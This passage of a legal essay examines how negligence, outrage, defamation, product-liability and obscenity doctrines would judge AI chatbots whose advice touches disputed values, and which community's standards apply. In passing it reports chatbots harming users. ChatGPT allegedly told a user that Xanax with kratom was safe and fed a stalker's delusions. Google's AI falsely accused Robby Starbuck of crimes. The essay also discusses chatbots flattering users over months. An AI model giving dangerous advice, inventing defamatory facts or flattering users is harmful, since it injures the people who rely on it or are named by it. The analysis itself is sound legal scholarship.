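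Tobia's blend works best where a compromise is possible. He imagines people who disagree on whether a shop should take returns for four, five or six weeks, where someone who wanted six would accept five. His questions all had numerical answers, which makes it easy for the reasonable answer to fall in the middle. Whether a chatbot should tell the woman to attend church has no acceptable midpoint, because telling her to go every other Sunday would satisfy nobody.

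Miller, one of the two critics, had earlier analysed a rule that avoids compromise, in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*. Under this "union rule", conduct is reasonable if even one person whose view counts finds it reasonable, so a jury would have to be unanimous to find negligence. The rule resembles Justice Stevens's position in *Pope* that a sexual work deserves protection if some reasonable people see serious value in it. It would defeat nearly every claim over religious or political advice, whichever side brought the claim.

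### The reasonable woman and the reasonable believer

In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court held that judges in harassment cases should take the viewpoint of a reasonable woman. Kerry Ellison, who worked for the Internal Revenue Service in California, was frightened when Sterling Gray, a colleague she hardly knew, kept approaching her and writing her strange, intense letters. The trial judge thought the incidents were trivial and ruled against her, but the appeals court revived her suit. Judge Robert Beezer reasoned that women are more often victims of sexual violence, so they have grounds to fear behaviour that many men would dismiss. He thought the supposedly neutral "reasonable person" standard tended to reflect a man's viewpoint.

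The dissenting judge wanted the same standard for both sexes. Jaeger notes that the same appeals court later judged a case about racial hostility at work from the viewpoint of the plaintiff's racial or ethnic group. The Supreme Court has since preferred the phrase "reasonable person", though in 1998 it added that this person stands in the plaintiff's position.

*Ellison* was an employment case, not a negligence case, but Beezer's criticism applies to both. If most jurors in a city have no religion, they probably imagine a reasonable person who has none either, which puts a devout plaintiff at a disadvantage that jury instructions don't address. An atheist plaintiff faces the same problem in a small religious town.

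This doesn't mean courts should create a "reasonable Baptist" standard. Beezer admitted that women differ among themselves, but he could point to a danger that men also recognize once someone explains it. To apply a reasonable Baptist standard, a court would have to decide whether losing one's faith is an injury, which is what the parties dispute. The woman belonged to her parents' church when the conversations began but had left it by the time she sued, so the company could also argue that the right viewpoint was that of people who are glad they left. And the First Amendment generally stops judges from deciding what a religion teaches, which they would have to do to describe its reasonable member.

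A narrower use of Beezer's idea seems safer. A secular juror may not realize that someone who leaves a close religious community can lose her friends, job and home within a month. Evidence of this would help the juror judge how much harm the company should have foreseen, without requiring him to share the community's beliefs.

### The price of a lost religion

Fifteen years after the radio case, Hand tried to make negligence more exact. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

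B < P × L

Economists usually apply the formula to the risk that a particular precaution would remove. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of suffering a $500,000 loss. The company can expect ten such losses a year, totaling $5 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the risk, preventing five losses totaling $2.5 million. Because the safeguard costs less than the losses it would prevent, a company that didn't install it would be negligent.

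This calculation works if the loss is a medical bill. If the loss is estrangement from a religion, jurors can agree on its probability and the cost of the safeguard and still disagree about whether the defendant was negligent, because they may value the loss differently.

| A juror's value for one estrangement | Yearly loss that the safeguard prevents | Was care due at $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
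| $500,000 | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $400,000 | $2 million | No, the two sides are equal |
| $0 | $0 | No |
| A benefit of $100,000 | None, and users lose $500,000 in benefits | No |

The moral dispute is now a dispute about L, and averaging the jurors' figures doesn't resolve it. If six devout jurors say $500,000 and the other six say zero, the mean is $250,000, the safeguard prevents only $1.25 million in losses, and the company wins. If the devout jurors say $1 million instead, the mean is $500,000 and the company loses. The outcome changes without any juror changing sides, because the devout jurors named a higher figure, which they may have done sincerely or after calculating what would change the result.

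B also depends on the juror's values. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging people to leave their churches will also block conversations that some users badly want. A secular juror would add those users' loss to the $2 million, while a devout juror might not consider it a loss.

The formula is still useful when a case involves both agreed and disputed losses. If each estrangement also brings $450,000 in hospital bills and lost wages, the safeguard prevents $2.25 million in losses that everyone accepts, and the jurors can find the company negligent without putting a dollar value on faith. If those agreed losses come to only $100,000 each, the safeguard isn't worth its cost unless the jurors add some value for faith, and a judge could see that the moral dispute would decide the case.

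Jaeger's experiments suggest that jurors may not reason this way. He also cites studies by the economist Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors often punished companies for explicitly calculating costs and benefits. Even in a secular city, jurors would probably punish a company for an internal memo that valued its users' religion at zero.

### A reasonable company or a reasonable AI

Lawyers disagree on whether jurors in these suits should compare the reasonable person with the company being sued or with the chatbot the user dealt with.

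Rane proposes that researchers build and test AI systems to behave as a reasonable person would. She thinks the kind of mistakes a system makes matters as well as the number, because people can anticipate and work around mistakes that a human might make. She reads *Vaughan* as a warning to developers that a company can't excuse a harm by pointing out that AI models are known to be erratic, just as Menlove couldn't excuse himself by his own poor judgment.

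Rane makes a similar point with *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), from Mississippi. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat's role in it was not. In her view, a developer who knows that a model behaves unpredictably can't escape liability just because a particular accident was strange.

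Rane's proposal is strongest where people already know what reasonable behaviour is. She mentions a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against an airline whose chatbot had given a customer invented information. The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation and could check the chatbot's answer against the airline's own policy, but no such document exists for advice about God. Rane accepts that reasonableness varies between places. She gives the example of drones over African wildlife parks, where a system built in an American laboratory may mistake a farmer protecting his livestock for a poacher. A company whose chatbot gives religious advice in both Alabama and Amsterdam also faces different ideas of what is reasonable, and better engineering can't solve that problem.

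The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), has suggested that an AI would be reasonable at a task if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AIs who do it. This comparison could work well for driving, since everyone counts crashes the same way. For conversations about faith, someone would first have to decide which departures from a church to count as harm, which is the same problem the formula has with L.

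Other proposals focus on the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a "reasonable AI developer" and would treat weak safeguards, missing human oversight and poor training choices as evidence of breach. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is about AI agents that carry out tasks, would ask whether a developer built in specific features that make the system cooperate properly with its user, on the grounds that most judges and jurors lack the expertise to assess an AI's output. That is less true of chatbots that talk about religion, because jurors have plenty of opinions about religious advice, though disagreement among them would be a problem.

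In moral disputes, judging the developer's choices has the advantage that users on both sides could ask for the same precautions, such as tests for flattery over long conversations. This is also true of the design claims that can get past a First Amendment defence. The advantage disappears when the plaintiff attacks a rule about content. If the company told its model to speak frankly about religion, the jurors would have to decide what frankness is worth to decide whether that instruction was careless.

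### Pharmacists, therapists and pastors

Jurors can more easily imagine a reasonable person doing a familiar job, and chatbots do parts of many jobs. If a profession already has a standard of care, a court could apply it to a chatbot doing that profession's work.

Sam Nelson died after ChatGPT told him that he could safely take Xanax with kratom. A pharmacist is a natural comparison for the chatbot in his case. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knew about a customer's allergies had to warn her that a drug was dangerous for someone like her. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user has told it what they have taken, and the danger of combining drugs doesn't depend on anyone's religious beliefs.

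Therapists have broader duties, which can extend to people who aren't their patients. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realizes, or by professional standards should realize, that a patient is seriously dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

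Vandana Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have alerted someone before the Florida State University shooting resembles *Tarasoff* only in part, because Tarasoff's killer had made her identity clear to a professional who was treating him. Courts outside California have not always followed *Tarasoff*, and a Florida appeals court declined to do so in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). A wide duty to report may also deter users from talking about violent thoughts, or about leaving a strict family, if they think the company will tell someone.

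Professional standards are firmest where the profession agrees. Therapists can testify with some confidence about what to do when a patient mentions suicide. They have no comparable consensus on whether a patient should leave her church, and many would say it isn't their place to decide.

Pastoral counselling, the profession closest to the woman's complaint, has almost no legal standard of care. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, killed himself in 1979 after pastors at a California church had counselled him, and his parents sued. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose a duty on the pastors to refer him to a psychiatrist. It thought such a duty would be impractical for religious counsellors, and quite possibly unconstitutional, because religions differ so widely in their teachings. A company could argue that its chatbot's religious advice deserves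 the same treatment. The woman would answer that she used a commercial product, not a church, and that a pastor's congregation knows what he believes.

The main objection to all these comparisons is that no settled human role fits a chatbot, which in one evening may check a prescription, write a love scene, criticize a sermon and comfort someone who can't sleep. A friend who gives bad advice about religion generally owes no damages, while a psychologist who pressures a patient might. Lawyers will pick the role that suits their client, and the choice of role could decide the case before the jurors consider anything the chatbot wrote.

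Courts could limit that choice by relying on how the company presented the product. If it offers a character described as a licensed therapist, as Character.AI did, jurors can fairly expect some of a therapist's care. If it openly sells a chatbot as a Catholic adviser, a user has little reason to complain that it defends Catholicism. If it sells a general-purpose chatbot, it has made neither promise, and jurors may be able to borrow only therapists' caution about imposing their own values. The chatbot would then help the woman think about her church without pushing her either way. Some believers wouldn't consider even this neutral, because they think a person who says nothing while a friend loses her faith has failed her.

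## Outrage, reputation and consumer expectations

In a negligence case, jurors use what they know of the community's habits and opinions to imagine one careful person. Other torts depend more directly on the public's reaction. Jurors may have to decide whether a company's conduct would outrage people, whether its chatbot's statements would make people think less of someone, or whether ordinary users expected the chatbot to be safer.

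### The average person's exclamation

To prove the tort of outrage, also called intentional infliction of emotional distress, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused her severe distress. She usually doesn't need a physical injury, so a woman whose only loss is her faith could try to bring this claim.

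Most American courts take their definition of outrageous conduct from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The conduct must be "utterly intolerable in a civilized community", so insults and petty cruelty aren't enough. In the typical case, an average member of that community would exclaim "Outrageous!" on hearing the facts.

Judges have complained that this passage gives little guidance. Oregon's supreme court quoted it and found it of "minimal aid" in *Rockhill v. Pollard*, a case about a doctor who sent a mother and her badly injured baby out into the cold after a car crash. In *Massey v. Massey*, a Texas divorce case, jurors awarded a wife $362,000 for her husband's outrageous conduct during the marriage. Justice Nathan Hecht objected in dissent that nobody had explained what made the conduct outrageous, and that the real standard was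 the personal opinion of whoever had to decide.

Judge Johnson explained in a Pennsylvania appeal that the judge first decides whether anyone could reasonably regard the conduct as outrageous, and leaves the question to the jury if reasonable people may differ. This test is awkward to apply when people's values conflict. If a chatbot tells a woman to leave her church, half her county might condemn the advice and the other half approve. Reasonable people would then differ, which seems to favor sending the claim to a jury. But the conduct must also go beyond "all possible bounds of decency", and advice that half the county would give is within some decent people's bounds. A judge who takes "all" seriously should dismiss her claim, and also the claim of a woman whom a chatbot told to stay.

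The way a chatbot treats a user offers better grounds for finding outrage. Under the Restatement, conduct can be outrageous because someone abuses authority or exploits a weakness he knows about. Suppose the woman told the chatbot that she had been in hospital for depression, and it told her every night that her parents wanted her dead. Devout and secular jurors could both call that outrageous. They could also do so if it had told the same lie about her secular friends to keep her in the church. California's supreme court drew a similar line in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988). It let two former members of the Unification Church sue over recruiters hiding their ties to the church, but not over warnings that God would punish them for leaving.

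Florida plaintiffs also face the usual requirement there of offensive physical contact, which helped to defeat Megan Garcia's claim.

### Whose intent counts

Under New Jersey's model jury instruction, a defendant acts intentionally only if they mean both to do the act and to cause distress, and recklessly if they deliberately disregard a high probability that distress will follow. Courts don't treat a language model as a person with a state of mind, so the plaintiff has to look for intent or recklessness among the company's staff, who usually haven't read the conversation.

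Recklessness is easier to allege, but the number of users makes it hard to apply. Suppose the staff know that conversations of this kind will severely distress about 20 of the chatbot's 10 million users each year. Somebody will almost certainly be distressed, but the chance for any one user is two in a million. A judge would have to decide which of these probabilities must be high for the conduct to count as reckless.

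A plaintiff suing for outrage over a chatbot would need allegations about what particular people knew, such as a warning they received about a particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes an April 2026 suit in which a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's safety system deactivated his account, an employee restored it after a review the next day, and OpenAI later called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. Doe doesn't sue for outrage, but a plaintiff who did would need allegations like these.

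### Why jurors can't punish public speech as outrageous

In November 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a famous minister, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Jurors rejected Falwell's libel claim because they found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, but they awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. Virginia's emotional distress tort covered conduct that offends "generally accepted standards of decency or morality", so the jurors were applying a community standard almost explicitly.

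In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award without dissent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist called the parody a poor relation of the political cartoon. He thought public debate would lose little without it if a principled standard could separate the two, but he doubted that one existed. He wrote that outrageousness has "an inherent subjectiveness about it" and would let jurors award damages because they disliked the expression. A public figure therefore has to prove that the publication contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher acted with actual malice, meaning it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

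Albert Snyder wasn't a public figure. His son Matthew, a Marine, died in Iraq, and members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed about 1,000 feet from the funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". The church teaches that God punishes America for tolerating homosexuality. Snyder saw only the tops of the signs and learned what they said from the evening news. A jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the award.

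Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people holding "God Bless America" signs on the same spot would have owed no damages, so the jury had punished the message. A verdict based only on a chatbot's advice to leave a church would also punish the message. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, thought the church had plenty of other ways to express its opinions and had no right to "brutalize" a private person at his son's funeral.

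Roberts relied on the fact that Westboro was discussing public issues in a public place. He wrote that the First Amendment often gives weaker protection to speech on purely private matters, and that judges have to consider the speech's content, form and context. One of his examples was a credit report sent to only five subscribers, who had agreed not to pass it on. A chatbot conversation often has a single reader and may concern only a private matter, such as whether she should phone her mother on Sunday. Roberts also noted that Westboro had no prior relationship with the Snyders, while a chatbot may have talked to a user every night for months.

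A company could reasonably reply that religion is a public subject even when two people discuss it privately, and that the woman began the conversation herself. The credit report contained false facts, so that case doesn't show that a state may punish private advice because jurors find it outrageous. If the model gives thousands of users similar advice, a verdict for one of them will also change what the others can read. Judges will probably allow outrage claims over private conversations in which a chatbot deceives or threatens users or exploits their illnesses, and dismiss claims that depend on the opinion it expressed.

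Without those limits, outrage would be a poor test for disputed values. The word "outrageous" gives a company almost no notice of what conduct to avoid. Jurors have little to rely on except their own reactions, and the next jury may react differently. Plaintiffs will find it easier to convince jurors that conduct was outrageous if most of the jurors share their morals. Unpopular opinions are safe mainly because judges can keep these claims away from juries.

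### Whose low opinion counts

Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements of fact. Judges in defamation cases have had to decide what to do when one group would despise a person for something that another group considers harmless or even admirable.

In *Peck v. Tribune Co.* (1909), a newspaper had printed a woman's picture in an advertisement in which a nurse recommended whiskey. The woman wasn't a nurse and didn't drink. Plenty of readers saw nothing shameful in whiskey, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it was enough if the advertisement would hurt her reputation with an important and respectable part of the community. He wrote that "liability is not a question of a majority vote". Similarly, under the Restatement, a statement can be defamatory if a "substantial and respectable minority" would see it that way.

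Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a man took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. His colleagues at a city hospital may shun him, while the members of his gun club may admire him. If it falsely says that a woman drives strangers to abortion clinics, her parish may shun her, while a feminist bookshop may invite her to speak. If courts counted only the majority's opinion, each case would depend on which reaction was more common. Under Holmes's rule, both people can sue because a large group would think less of them, and admiration from others is no defence. That admiration could still reduce the damages if only the admirers read the statement.

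The word "respectable" means that judges still have to choose between moral views. In the English case *Byrne v. Deane* (1937), a verse on a golf club's wall implied that a member had told the police about the club's illegal gambling machines. Other members might have despised him, but the judges held that right-thinking people wouldn't, so the member lost. Learned Hand gave more weight to the views people actually hold. In *Grant v. Reader's Digest* (1945), he let a lawyer sue over a statement that he had represented the Communist Party, even if only wrong-thinking people would think less of him for it.

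New York judges had a harder choice in *Laguerre v. Maurice* (2020), in which a man sued a pastor for allegedly telling the congregation, falsely, that the man was gay. Plaintiffs have to prove a financial loss for many statements, but courts presume harm from some especially damaging kinds. The judges held that falsely calling someone gay is no longer one of those kinds, because the law no longer treats being gay as shameful. The ruling respects gay people as equals, but a man whose friends all belong to that church might still lose them.

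Defamation covers few disputed moral harms, because moral advice is not a statement of fact. A chatbot that tells a daughter her parents' religion is oppressive has given an opinion. But if it falsely tells her that they beat her sister, the parents could sue, because a statement to just one person can be defamatory, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out.

Within those limits, defamation does well on the five fairness questions. Both the company and the court can check a factual claim about a named person. Moral groups get fairly equal treatment because none needs a majority, and different juries should at least agree on whether the man was at the Capitol. The main weakness is that defamation doesn't protect a minority if judges don't think its morals are respectable.

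### What Robby Starbuck still has to prove

The current test case is a Delaware suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely put him at the January 6 riot, but later dropped the case. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he wants $15 million from Google. A Google spokesman said the claims mostly concerned errors by an earlier chatbot, Bard, that the company addressed in 2023.

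In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, all from August to October 2025. The statements, generated by Google's AI, include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had shot a man in the leg and, on four occasions, that he was involved in the January 6 riot. Google doesn't contend that any of this is true.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She had to decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, under what the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". Most of the remaining questions are factual, starting with who received the statements. Starbuck mentions his children, his colleagues, two people who approached him, and 2,843,917 users, a number that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on an AI he called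 unreliable, but Adams answered that she couldn't assume at this stage that its output was never true. Evidence will also have to show which warnings about accuracy those users saw, and what Starbuck had told Google's lawyers in two notices he sent before the statements appeared.

For this motion, both sides accept that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. He must show that the people at Google responsible for the output acted with that malice, which is as difficult as showing intent in an outrage claim. He relies partly on another statement by the AI, that its makers had deliberately biased it against their political opponents. Adams called this theory sensational but wouldn't reject it before seeing evidence. The notices are probably more useful to him, because a company that learns of a false statement and does nothing has arguably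 chosen not to correct it.

Nobody has yet argued over whose opinion of Starbuck counts. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, and almost everyone thinks less of a rapist. The January 6 statements are different, because some of his supporters might admire him for the alleged conduct and many of his opponents already dislike him. Jurors could find those statements defamatory and still struggle to decide how much they harmed his reputation. He may not need to prove that harm, since Adams accepted his alleged distress, including fear of an attack on his family, as enough damage for the case to continue.

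### What an ordinary user expects

If a court treats a chatbot app as a product, a user can also claim that its design was defective. California has two tests for this, which Justice Mathew Tobriner set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a case brought by a high-lift loader operator who was hit by falling lumber. A design is defective if the product doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's benefits don't outweigh its dangers. The notes to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, quote a later court's statement that no single definition of "defect" works in every context.

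Jurors can apply the consumer expectations test from experience when the accident is simple. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), the Supreme Court of California let a passenger use it after a sharp turn threw her from a bus seat with no handrail within reach. The court narrowed the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case brought by Terri Soule, whose ankles broke when a collision drove her Camaro's wheel into the floor beneath her feet. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they have no idea how its frame should behave in a crash like hers, so the jurors should have weighed the design's risks and benefits instead. Soule kept her award because the mistake probably hadn't changed the verdict.

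Complicated technology doesn't rule out the consumer expectations test. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), Honda argued that air bags were too sophisticated for the test. The appeals court still let a driver try to show that people expect an air bag to open in a high-speed, head-on collision.

Jane Doe relies on the consumer expectations test in her claim against ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that she will succeed, because product claims generally require physical injury to a person or property. The woman who left her church would have the same problem.

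No court appears to have decided what ordinary users expect of a chatbot's morals. Users probably share a few minimum expectations, such as that it won't turn a request for a recipe into a sex scene or encourage them to hurt themselves. They are much less likely to agree on whether it should defend their church. A devout user may expect respect for her faith and a secular user may expect frankness, while many others have never thought about it and would have to invent an expectation for the trial. The consumer expectations test also concerns safety, and a user who expected the chatbot to share her values may only be disappointed when it doesn't.

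Expectations also change with the product. If chatbots flatter everyone for ten years, people will come to expect flattery, and the consumer expectations test will give them less protection from it.

The risk-benefit test doesn't depend on what users expect, but jurors must again put a value on the disputed harm. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Demara v. Raymond Corp* (2017). If jurors value each user's estrangement from their religion at $400,000, the $2 million safeguard against it costs exactly as much as it saves. The company then wins a negligence claim, because the plaintiff hasn't shown that it should have paid for the safeguard, but loses under *Barker*, because it hasn't shown that leaving the safeguard out did more good than harm.

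The consumer test is fairest where expectations are shared. The company has notice of them, jurors can check them against its advertising, and both churchgoers could rely on them to complain about months of flattery. Where values are disputed, the test gives companies little notice, and one jury may imagine a devout consumer while the next imagines a secular one. A user with unusual convictions does worst, because she isn't the ordinary consumer. In a defamation case, her group's opinion could count even if most people didn't share it, but under the consumer test it probably wouldn't.

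## Deciding which community's standards apply

Jurors can't judge what a community accepts until someone defines the community. Suppose the man who regrets his explicit role play lives in a small Mississippi town and the company that sold it to him is in San Francisco. Most of his neighbours might find the scene patently offensive, while most people in San Francisco might not. A court could apply the standards of the jurors' own district, the state, the nation, all adults online, or the people who use the chatbot.

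Most of the law on which community's standards apply comes from obscenity cases, where the choice affects the tests for prurient interest and patent offensiveness but not the test for serious value. The same choice arises when jurors rely on local opinion to decide whether a company was careless or its conduct was outrageous, but judges in those cases rarely discuss it.

### Why Miller allowed a state standard

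When Brennan introduced community standards in *Roth*, he didn't say how large a community was. *Imagine a Community* (Albert, 2023) describes the confusion that followed. Some lower courts applied a national standard and others a local one, and some commentators thought the phrase referred to a period instead of a place. In 1964 Brennan argued for a national standard because the Constitution is national. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that nobody could prove such a standard existed.

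In *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court sided mostly with Warren. Burger approved the trial judge's instruction that jurors apply California's standards. He treated prurient appeal and patent offensiveness as questions of fact, and thought the nation "simply too big and too diverse" for a single answer. People in Maine or Mississippi didn't have to accept public depictions that Las Vegas or New York tolerated. Burger's argument also protects tolerant places, since a national standard might remove material their residents accept.

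In *Miller v. California*, Chief Justice Burger held only that the Constitution doesn't require a national standard. A year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, the Court let trial judges tell jurors to apply "community standards" without specifying a place.

Statewide standards make sense in some ways. The legislature that lists the forbidden sexual conduct answers to the same people whose standards the jurors apply, and a publisher must learn 50 standards instead of thousands. The MPAA, the film studios' trade association, urged Alaska to require statewide standards because of the burden of "a myriad of conflicting local standards". But a large state can be nearly as divided as the country, so Burger's objection to a national standard also applies to a statewide standard in California.

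### A brochure mailed to 55,000 people

In 1970 a presidential commission published a report on obscenity and pornography. William Hamling and his colleagues then sold their own edition with explicit photographs added. In January 1971 they mailed about 55,000 people a brochure advertising it, which included a collage of the photographs. Federal prosecutors in southern California charged them with mailing obscene material. The jurors couldn't agree on the book but convicted them over the brochure, and Hamling got four years in prison and a $32,000 fine.

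The trial judge had told the jurors to apply the standards "generally held throughout this country", and he mentioned national standards 18 times. He also excluded a student's survey of 718 San Diego residents because San Diego was only part of the nation. According to the defence, a substantial majority of those surveyed thought the brochure should be available to the public.

In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided after *Miller*, Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a five-justice majority that jurors in a federal obscenity case may draw on what they know of the community they come from. He compared this to how jurors use their own knowledge of how a "reasonable" person behaves. In Hamling's case, the community was the Southern District of California, which covered San Diego and Imperial Counties. Rehnquist added that the Constitution doesn't fix any precise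 area, and that a judge may admit evidence about other places if it would help.

The trial judge had therefore described too large a community. Rehnquist upheld the convictions anyway, because he thought the mistake probably hadn't affected the verdict. The instruction still kept jurors from judging the material by their own opinions or by the reactions of an unusually sensitive person.

Brennan found this hard to believe. In *Miller*, the Court had assumed that local and national standards could lead to different verdicts, and the excluded survey suggested that San Diego was fairly tolerant. His larger objection was that local standards would lead national distributors to censor themselves. Prosecutors could bring a case where the sender had mailed the material, where it arrived, or in any district it passed through, so national distributors would have to satisfy "every hamlet into which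 their goods may wander". Since nobody can discover all those standards, distributors would hold back lawful material, and readers in tolerant places would lose it too.

The best argument for a district standard is that jurors know something about the people around them. But a federal district is an administrative unit that few people think of as their community. The Middle District of Florida, for example, runs from Jacksonville through Orlando and Tampa to Fort Myers.

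Fifteen years after *Hamling*, a Los Angeles company that sold recorded sexual messages by telephone made an argument like Brennan's. Congress had banned obscene commercial calls, and the company said the ban forced it to suit every message to the least tolerant community. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). They said the company could tailor its messages to the places it chose to serve, and that it bore the burden of doing so. It could hire operators to find out where callers were, or arrange with the telephone company to block calls from some areas.

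### Five opinions about the internet

In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime to put commercial material "harmful to minors" on the web where minors could see it. Jurors would apply community standards to decide what was harmful. A federal appeals court kept the law on hold, reasoning that websites couldn't restrict access by location, so the most puritan community would set the rule for everyone.

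In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed only that using community standards didn't by itself make the Child Online Protection Act too broad. They sent the case back to the appeals court. The law stayed blocked and never took effect.

The justices disagreed about almost everything else. Thomas, joined by Rehnquist and Scalia, thought *Hamling* and *Sable* settled the question. In their view, a publisher who wants to be judged only by certain communities should use a medium that reaches only those communities. Kennedy, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, disagreed because a law that drives people off an entire medium suppresses too much speech. An artist might put work online only for neighbours who like avant-garde art, but couldn't keep out an eavesdropper from a conservative town, and the law would make that eavesdropper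 "the arbiter of propriety on the Web". Still, Kennedy wanted the appeals court to first determine how much speech the law covered.

Justice O'Connor (2002) wanted a national standard for the internet. The jurors in Miller v. California had applied the standards of the whole state, which had more than 33 million people and cities as different as Berkeley and Bakersfield. She thought that jurors who could generalize about California could also generalize about the country. Breyer believed that Congress had meant the standards of the nation's adults. Kennedy doubted that a national standard would help much, because each jury would apply it in its own way. O'Connor and Breyer accepted that some variation would remain, but regarded it as a normal consequence of using juries.

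Stevens, the only dissenter, would have kept the law blocked. According to Oyez, he wrote that community standards originally protected material that offended only the least tolerant people, but on the internet had become "a sword, rather than a shield".

The government had warned of the opposite danger, according to a FindLaw column written before the ruling. If a rural area couldn't set the standard for New York, the government argued, New York would set it for the rural area. Both sides had a point, because when a publisher can't separate its audiences, any local rule lets one place control what people elsewhere can read, either by banning material or by allowing it.

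### Kilbride, Little and the unresolved split

Jeffrey Kilbride and James Schaffer sent spam that advertised pornographic websites, using servers in the Netherlands and a company in Mauritius. At their trial, the judge told the jurors that the community whose standards they were applying had no precise geographic boundary, and the jurors convicted both men. On appeal, they argued that email required a national standard.

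In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, agreed. It reasoned that someone who sends an email can't control where the recipient will open it, so it would be unfair to impose on the sender the burden that *Sable* put on the seller of recorded messages. It still upheld the convictions because the law had been too unclear for the trial judge's mistake to be plain.

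The Ninth Circuit reached this result by combining the Supreme Court's separate opinions from 2002. *Distilling Ashcroft* (Ashcroft, 2011) argues that the judges pieced together a holding the Supreme Court never made. Albert also thinks they probably misread the case. The criticism seems right, since only O'Connor and Breyer supported a national standard and Kennedy expressly declined to choose.

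Paul Little, a Los Angeles pornographer who performed as Max Hardcore, lost the same argument three months later. A postal inspector had ordered five of his DVDs to a post office box in Tampa, where his website servers were also located. A jury in the Middle District of Florida convicted him over the DVDs and five online trailers, and he was sentenced to 46 months in prison. In *USA v. Paul F. Little* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit refused to follow *Kilbride*. It regarded the passages favoring a national standard as nonbinding side remarks and approved a jury instruction to apply the Middle District's standards. The decision was unpublished, so it doesn't formally bind later panels.

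Fordham IPLJ's *The Internet, Obscenity, and Community Standards* (2011) adds that a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., also chose the local standard, and suggested that the Supreme Court might have to settle the question. The Court hasn't done so, and no later appeals court appears to have resolved the split. Part of the reason, according to Albert, is that the government had won *Kilbride*, Little didn't take the issue further, and federal prosecutions of people who made pornography with consenting adults ended in 2014. The split may matter again if Steven Anderegg's remaining charges go to trial in Wisconsin, which is in neither circuit.

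A national standard has the strongest claim in principle, because people expect a constitutional right to mean the same thing wherever they live. Blackman (2009), in *Is Internet Obscenity Based On National or Community Standards*, asks whether the Constitution has a "geography clause" that makes rights vary by place. A national standard also gives an unpopular reader in a strict town some protection from his neighbours. But Kagan (2010) asks what such a standard would be and how a court would create and apply it, and *Kilbride* left those questions to jurors, who know their own county much better than the other 3,000.

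### The least tolerant of 94 districts

The United States has 94 federal judicial districts. Suppose a company publishes an explicit scene nationwide, and each district independently has a 5 percent chance of condemning it. Each then has a 95 percent chance of accepting it, so the chance that all 94 accept it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 94 times, or about 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one condemns it is

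1 − 0.95^94 ≈ 0.992

Even if the jury in any one community would very probably accept a scene, some other jury would almost certainly find it obscene, so a cautious company won't publish it anywhere.

The districts wouldn't really be independent, because their residents watch the same films and belong to many of the same churches. So a scene that shocks jurors in Ohio will probably shock jurors in Indiana. The table shows how much this matters.

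| How the districts behave | Chance that at least one condemns the scene | Average number that condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| All 94 decide independently | 99.2% | 4.7 |
| Ten groups, each of which always agrees internally | 40.1% | 4.7 |
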